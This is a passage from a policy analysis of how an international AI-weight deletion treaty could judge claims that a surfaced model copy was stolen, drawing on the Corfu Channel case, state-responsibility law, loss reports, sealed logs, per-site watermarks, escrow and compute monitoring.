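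Some of the evidence that Albania knew about the minelaying came from its own behaviour. It had watched the strait closely that year and had fired towards two British cruisers in May. Once it knew about the minefield, it protested against the British minesweepers but not against the mines. It didn't warn shipping or open an inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission immediately. The Court thought Albania would act this way if it knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

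The judges also wanted to know whether Albanian lookouts could have missed the operation. Their naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours close to the coast, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past a monastery where Albania had kept a lookout post. Observers there heard and saw it.

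Eleven of the sixteen judges held Albania responsible because it had known about the mines and failed to warn the ships, according to *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment. The Court never established who had laid the mines.

### What the judgment would mean for Party A

If a treaty body followed the Court, Party A would not have to prove its innocence when its model was found abroad. But it would have to explain how it had protected the weights, what its records showed and what it had done to find the thief, rather than just say that hackers must have taken the file. A government that believed a rival had stolen its best model would normally investigate and fix the gap in its security. If A had done neither, its inaction would count against it, as Albania's did.

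The Court's standard of proof would be very hard to meet. In the earlier example, once a copy surfaced, the chance that A had kept one was 31 percent, or 92 percent if A's security was excellent. Even 92 percent leaves room for reasonable doubt. The evidence against Albania was unusually good because ships had to work for hours within sight of a guarded coast, and experts could repeat the experiment. Nobody can run a similar test of whether A's officials knew about a hidden drive.

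But the Court found Albania responsible without deciding who laid the mines. A treaty body could similarly find that A knew about a theft and failed to report it, without deciding the hardest question, whether A had also kept a copy. Levi doubted that outsiders could prove what officials knew about a nuclear theft in time. For weights, the proof might be an alarm from a monitoring system or a message from a security engineer, which is more than investigators of stolen uranium would usually have.

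The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and above its limits is aiming for superintelligence, so accusers don't have to prove intent. A deletion treaty could likewise presume that A kept a copy whenever one surfaced, unless A showed otherwise. But if Barnett is right that nobody can yet prove a deletion, A could not rebut the presumption, and compliant victims of theft would lose every case.

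The judgment also limits what accusers may do to get evidence. The British navy had swept Albanian waters without permission, and Britain said it feared that someone would remove the mines first. The Court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on what the sweep had found. A state that hacked into A's servers to secure the evidence might therefore win its case against A and still have broken the law.

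### When theft is a legal excuse

A party might concede that a forbidden copy exists but argue that it couldn't have prevented the theft. Lawyers call this defence force majeure. Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility, reproduced in Trans-Lex's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), sets out its conditions. An irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control must have made it "materially impossible" for the state to do what it had promised. The defence fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or together with other causes, or if the state had accepted the risk.

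Theft would rarely meet these conditions. A thief who copies a file doesn't prevent its owner from destroying the original, so a party that kept a copy can't use Article 23 as a defence, even if its theft claim is true. The defence matters only if the treaty makes each party responsible for every copy in the world, because a party can't delete a file on a thief's drive. Even then, other states could argue that a party with weak security had brought the loss on itself. A top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service, against defences built to stop it, would come closest to an irresistible force.

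The wording of the deletion clause also affects which state has to prove what. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the articles, explains in its commentary that the accusing state must normally prove that the other state is responsible. But a state that relies on an excuse such as force majeure must justify it, because it is often the only one that knows all the facts.

If the treaty requires each party to destroy every copy it holds, A's theft claim is a denial, and the accusers must prove that A kept a copy. If the treaty instead requires each party to ensure that no copy exists anywhere, the surfaced copy is a breach, and A must prove the theft. The second wording would excuse some cheats, although it looks stricter. In the example with a 30 percent theft rate, one in six parties that could truthfully prove a theft had also kept a copy. A better treaty would require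 each party to destroy what it holds and add separate duties to protect the weights and report losses. A careless party would then have breached its duty to protect the weights, and would not have to be treated as if it had kept its model.

### When the other parties may suspend the treaty

If investigators establish that A kept a copy, the other parties may want to stop complying too. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) allows this after a material breach. That includes violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty", and a deletion clause would surely qualify.

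If one party breaches a treaty that has only two parties, the other may suspend or end it. If there are more parties, all the others may do so by unanimous agreement. A party especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party other than the violator may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Secretly keeping a model that could help its owner dominate the others might be such a breach.

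These rules could help Party B, which discovers three months before the deadline that a rival in the treaty has probably stolen its model. If the rival's copy is a material breach, B could claim to be especially affected and suspend its duty to delete. But under Article 65, B must tell the other parties what it intends to do and why, and then normally wait at least three months, so it would have to give notice almost immediately or argue special urgency. If the rival objected, the two would first have to seek a peaceful settlement.

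Suspending the treaty is a poor remedy once every party has deleted its over-threshold models. Suspension can't restore a model that B has already destroyed, and it might free every party to train a new one. The convention requires states to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption, which arguably rules out training another such model. But a party that had stopped trusting the treaty might not accept that reading.

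Article 60 sets no standard of evidence for alleging a breach, so a state that wanted to leave the treaty could cite any copy that surfaced. But the same article lets a treaty set its own consequences for violations. Drafters could reserve suspension for cases where investigators have established that a party kept a copy, and provide milder measures for the many cases where they can't tell.

### Where the possible clauses come from

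Existing proposals for verifying AI agreements contain some of the tools needed to judge a claim of theft. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists a model registry and a way of attesting to a model's fingerprint among possible mechanisms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes chips that log their own activity and separate devices that watch the data moving between chips. The researchers designed these tools to check how states train and use AI, so applying them to a disputed theft would go beyond their original purpose.

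| Clause | Basis |
|---|---|
| Declaring known thefts on joining | Inference from weapons declarations, such as those required of Iraq and Syria |
| Loss reports by a deadline | Nuclear precedent in INFCIRC/153; Levi proposed immunity for states that report nuclear thefts |
| Sealed logs and version records | Published AI proposals for related records, including those of Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues |
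| Separately marked copies | Inference from commercial practice, such as Mistral's watermark |
| Responsibility regardless of fault | Levi's proposal for North Korean nuclear material |
| Escrow for a robbed party | Inference from the law on suspending treaties |
| Monitoring a suspected thief's computing | Published AI proposals for monitoring in general, including that of Scher and colleagues; its use against a suspected thief is inference |
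| Costs for abusive accusations | Precedent in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention |

### Declaring thefts when a state joins

When it joins the treaty, each state could declare every known or suspected theft of an over-threshold model. It should also name every outsider who has lawfully held the weights, because weights can leak through a customer, as Miqu's did. These declarations would commit the state to an account before anyone knew which copy might surface, and would give the other parties a better idea of how many stolen copies exist.

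Some governments would refuse to admit that they had lost a model. Others might declare every minor intrusion, so that any copy that surfaced later would match one of their declarations. To discourage this, the treaty could require a date, a system, a model version and supporting logs for each declaration, and let inspectors examine that system. A dishonest party that declared many intrusions would then expose itself to many inspections. The treaty body could keep the declarations secret to protect honest parties from embarrassment and from other hackers.

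A state might later blame a theft that it had left off the list. The omission wouldn't prove that the state was lying, because it could have discovered the theft after joining. But the state would have to explain when and how it found out.

### What a loss report is worth

After joining, a party would have to file a loss report whenever someone could have copied the weights, in line with the nuclear rule in INFCIRC/153. The treaty might allow the party 72 hours after discovering an intruder to send a short notice, and another month to provide the details.

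The example of Party A, at the 30 percent theft rate, shows how much the treaty body could learn from such a report. For illustration, we assume that parties report 60 percent of real thefts before any copy surfaces, and that a party that kept a copy and had nothing stolen reports an invented theft 5 percent of the time. The first column below repeats the chances from the earlier example, and the other two split each one by whether A filed an early report.

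| Situation | A copy surfaces | It surfaces after an early report | It surfaces with no early report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained only | 0.0140 | 0.0007 | 0.0133 |
| Retained and stolen | 0.0108 | 0.0065 | 0.0043 |
| Stolen only | 0.0540 | 0.0324 | 0.0216 |
| **Chance that A kept a copy** | **31%** | **18%** | **45%** |

An early report lowers the chance that A kept a copy from 31 percent to about 18 percent. If A did not file one, the chance rises to about 45 percent. The effect of a report is larger for a party with excellent security. At a 1 percent theft rate, a report would lower that chance from 92 to 53 percent.

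A's report of a theft doesn't prove that A kept no copy, because A could truthfully report a theft and still have kept one. Such cases make up about nine-tenths of the 18 percent chance that A kept a copy. Even if nobody ever invented a theft, that chance would fall only to 17 percent. Silence wouldn't prove that A kept a copy either, since 55 percent of the parties in this example that reported no theft kept nothing.

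The benefit disappears if parties can make false reports without consequence. If every party that kept a copy and suffered no theft falsely reported one, a report would raise the estimated chance that the reporting party had cheated to 39 percent. Real victims would then look more suspicious for reporting truthfully.

Searching every party that reports a theft would discourage false claims, but it would also make a party with a hidden copy reluctant to report a real theft. If such parties reported only 20 percent of real thefts while honest ones still reported 60 percent, a report would lower the chance that a party was cheating to 8 percent, and silence would raise it to 50 percent.

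A search might also deter honest victims from reporting a theft. A deletion treaty could offer the immunity that Levi proposed for reports of nuclear theft, as long as the immunity didn't cover a hidden copy that inspectors found during the search. The treaty could punish late reports, but only if the party's own records showed that its officials had known about the theft.

### Records that nobody can rewrite

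A party that controls its own access logs could alter them after a copy surfaced. A hash function offers an easy way to detect this. It turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. A developer could send the treaty body the hash of each day's log while keeping the log secret. If the developer later altered the log, its hash would no longer match the one the treaty body held. The treaty body should also hold an encrypted copy of the log, in case the original disappears as Syria's cylinders did.

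A hash is too strict for version records, because rounding the weights or training them a little further would change it completely while leaving the model almost the same. The treaty body could instead record a small random sample of each version's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, sampling one in every million would give a million numbers, which fit in about two megabytes. That would be easily enough to recognise a rounded copy, but useless for running the model. Inspectors would need to take the sample from the real model, perhaps in the kind of jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose for confidential computations.

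A dishonest developer could put false entries in a sealed log from the beginning, or copy the weights by a route that no log covers. But it would have to invent the details in advance, without knowing which version of the weights would surface or what date it might later want to claim. Records outside its control could also expose the lie. For example, an internet provider might have no trace of a transfer that the developer's log describes.

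Baker and colleagues describe devices for monitoring data sent between chips, which could provide another independent record. They warn that states could probably get round these devices until researchers have made substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower protection need much less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

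### Marking each site's copy

Before the deletion, the treaty body could arrange for the weights at each site to carry a slightly different mark. Suppose A has three data centres and says that hackers broke into the first. If a copy surfaces with the third site's mark, A's account is wrong or incomplete. If it has the first site's mark, the account could be true, though somebody at A could also have taken the copy from that site.

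A developer that knew the marks could keep a copy with a contractor's mark and blame the contractor when the copy surfaced. Inspectors should therefore choose the marks and keep the method of reading them secret. Even so, a developer with copies from two sites could compare them, find the differences and try to remove or mix the marks. Further training might also gradually erase a mark.

Marks are therefore more useful against an ordinary thief or a careless contractor than against a determined government. The treaty body should draw no conclusion from a missing mark. A mark that contradicts A's story is better evidence if nobody outside the inspectorate knew how to forge it.

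### Responsibility for any copy that surfaces

Even with all these records, the treaty body may be unable to tell a cheat from a victim. The treaty could still try to deter cheating, as in Green and Porter's cartel model, by holding the original owner responsible for any copy that surfaces, whether or not the owner was at fault. This would also remove the force majeure defense, because each party would have accepted the risk of theft by signing.

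However, a rival that had stolen A's model could plant its copy to frame A. In the earlier example, stolen copies surfaced 20 percent of the time. Suppose framing raises that to 60 percent. To deter cheating, a penalty for every surfaced copy would have to be at least 6.1 times the value of the model, instead of 5.3 times. The expected loss for a party that complied would rise much more, from 32 percent of the model's value to 110 percent. A compliant party would expect to lose more from this clause than it could gain by secretly keeping the model, so it would have good reason not to join.

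A severe no-fault penalty is therefore a bad idea, but a mild version could avoid this objection. The owner of a surfaced copy would have to open its logs, accept extra inspections for a fixed period and help trace the file. A compliant party could manage these duties, and a rival would gain little by imposing them. Heavy penalties would require evidence that the party had kept a copy, lied in its reports or refused to cooperate. The mild duties would make investigators more likely to discover cheating, but wouldn't deter it by themselves.

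Planting a copy is also risky for the thief. A rival can't plant a model it never had, and the file's version and mark might show when and where somebody took it. Investigators should ask the source of the tip how it knew about the server. An intelligence agency may have a good reason not to answer, so the treaty body could hear the explanation in private.

Party A shouldn't escape responsibility merely by alleging that a rival planted the file. Albania made a similar argument, suggesting that somebody might have laid the minefield after the explosions, and one of its lawyers mentioned Greece as a possible culprit. The International Court of Justice rejected the later date as too improbable and dismissed the accusation against Greece as conjecture. Party A would need some evidence, such as an early loss report or traces of an intrusion.

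### Escrow for a party that has been robbed

Mild treatment after a copy surfaces doesn't solve Party B's earlier problem. Once B has deleted its own copy, the rival may be the only state with B's model. The treaty could let B put one copy in escrow. B would encrypt the weights, and several states would each hold part of the key, so nobody could use the model unless enough of them agreed. This would reduce the loss B fears, which is a term in the inequality that governs its choice.

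Every party would like to avoid deletion, so some would invent a theft to qualify for escrow. The treaty should offer it only to a party that filed a loss report before the deadline, opened its logs and let inspectors confirm that an intrusion had occurred. A party that passed these tests dishonestly would get a model it couldn't run without permission, which is worth much less than a secret copy.

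Deciding who may unlock the model is harder. If the United States and China both had to agree, and one had stolen the other's weights, the thief could keep the victim's copy locked forever. B would then have little reason to choose escrow over a hidden drive. If five states each held a piece of the key and any three pieces were enough, B could recover its model with the help of two neutral states. The rival might object that B and its allies could do the same without good cause, so the treaty would have to state the conditions for unlocking in advance. It could also confine the unlocked model to a supervised data centre, where B might use it to find flaws in its own systems.

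Escrow might never end, because nobody could verify that the rival had deleted the stolen copy. The parties could review the escrow every year and destroy the sealed copy once permitted models were about as capable. Until then, thieves might try to steal the sealed copy, and B might have hidden another. But investigators would still have an original to compare with any model that surfaced.

### Monitoring a suspected thief

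B would also like to know whether the rival is running B's model. The treaty could allow temporary extra monitoring of the rival's large computing clusters. If B had deposited a sample of its weights, inspectors could compare it with the models running there. They would report only whether they found a match, so B would learn nothing else about the rival's work. A finding of no match could also help a rival that had only distilled B's model.

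This kind of monitoring isn't ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months. A rival could run a stolen model on far fewer chips, so finding no match would show only that the model wasn't running on the clusters inspectors had checked. Even so, the rival couldn't use the model on a large scale without risking discovery.

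*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres keep a registry of what their chips do and that inspectors rerun some of the recorded work. To run B's model on a monitored cluster, a rival would have to make a false entry in the registry. If inspectors happened to rerun that entry, they would get a different result.

The suspect might refuse to cooperate because it had stolen the model, or because it didn't want inspectors near its own secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation when a suspect refuses, as nuclear inspectors may do, or make the refusal itself a violation. The second option is safer when the evidence of theft is weak, because the treaty body wouldn't have to guess why the suspect refused.

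Because B could abuse the clause to delay a competitor, it should have to provide specific evidence, such as the date of the intrusion and the version taken, and accept the same monitoring of its own clusters for the same period. An honest victim could accept these terms, but a party using the accusation to distract attention from its own hidden copy might not.

### Costs for abusive accusations

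Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand an inspection of another at short notice but prohibits unfounded requests. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. After an inspection, the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether the accuser should pay any of the costs.

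A deletion treaty could copy this, but a great power could easily afford to pay for an inspection. It might be more effective to suspend the abuser's right to demand inspections for a year, or to make the abuser accept an inspection itself.

Any such burden on accusers could also deter real victims, who already have many reasons to stay silent. In the earlier example, the chance that the rival had stolen B's model rose from 30 to 63 percent after an accusation. If the new burden halved the rates of both true and false accusations, the chance would still rise to 63 percent. The treaty body would learn of half as many real thefts and have no more reason to believe each accusation.

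The costs would help only if they deterred false accusations more than true ones. The treaty body should therefore impose them when it can show that the accuser knew its charge was false or had no basis for it. Failure to find a stolen copy wouldn't be enough, since a competent thief may have hidden it, and neither would an honest investigation that blamed the wrong state. Hugging Face made a similar mistake in July 2026, and punishing such mistakes would discourage victims from reporting thefts.
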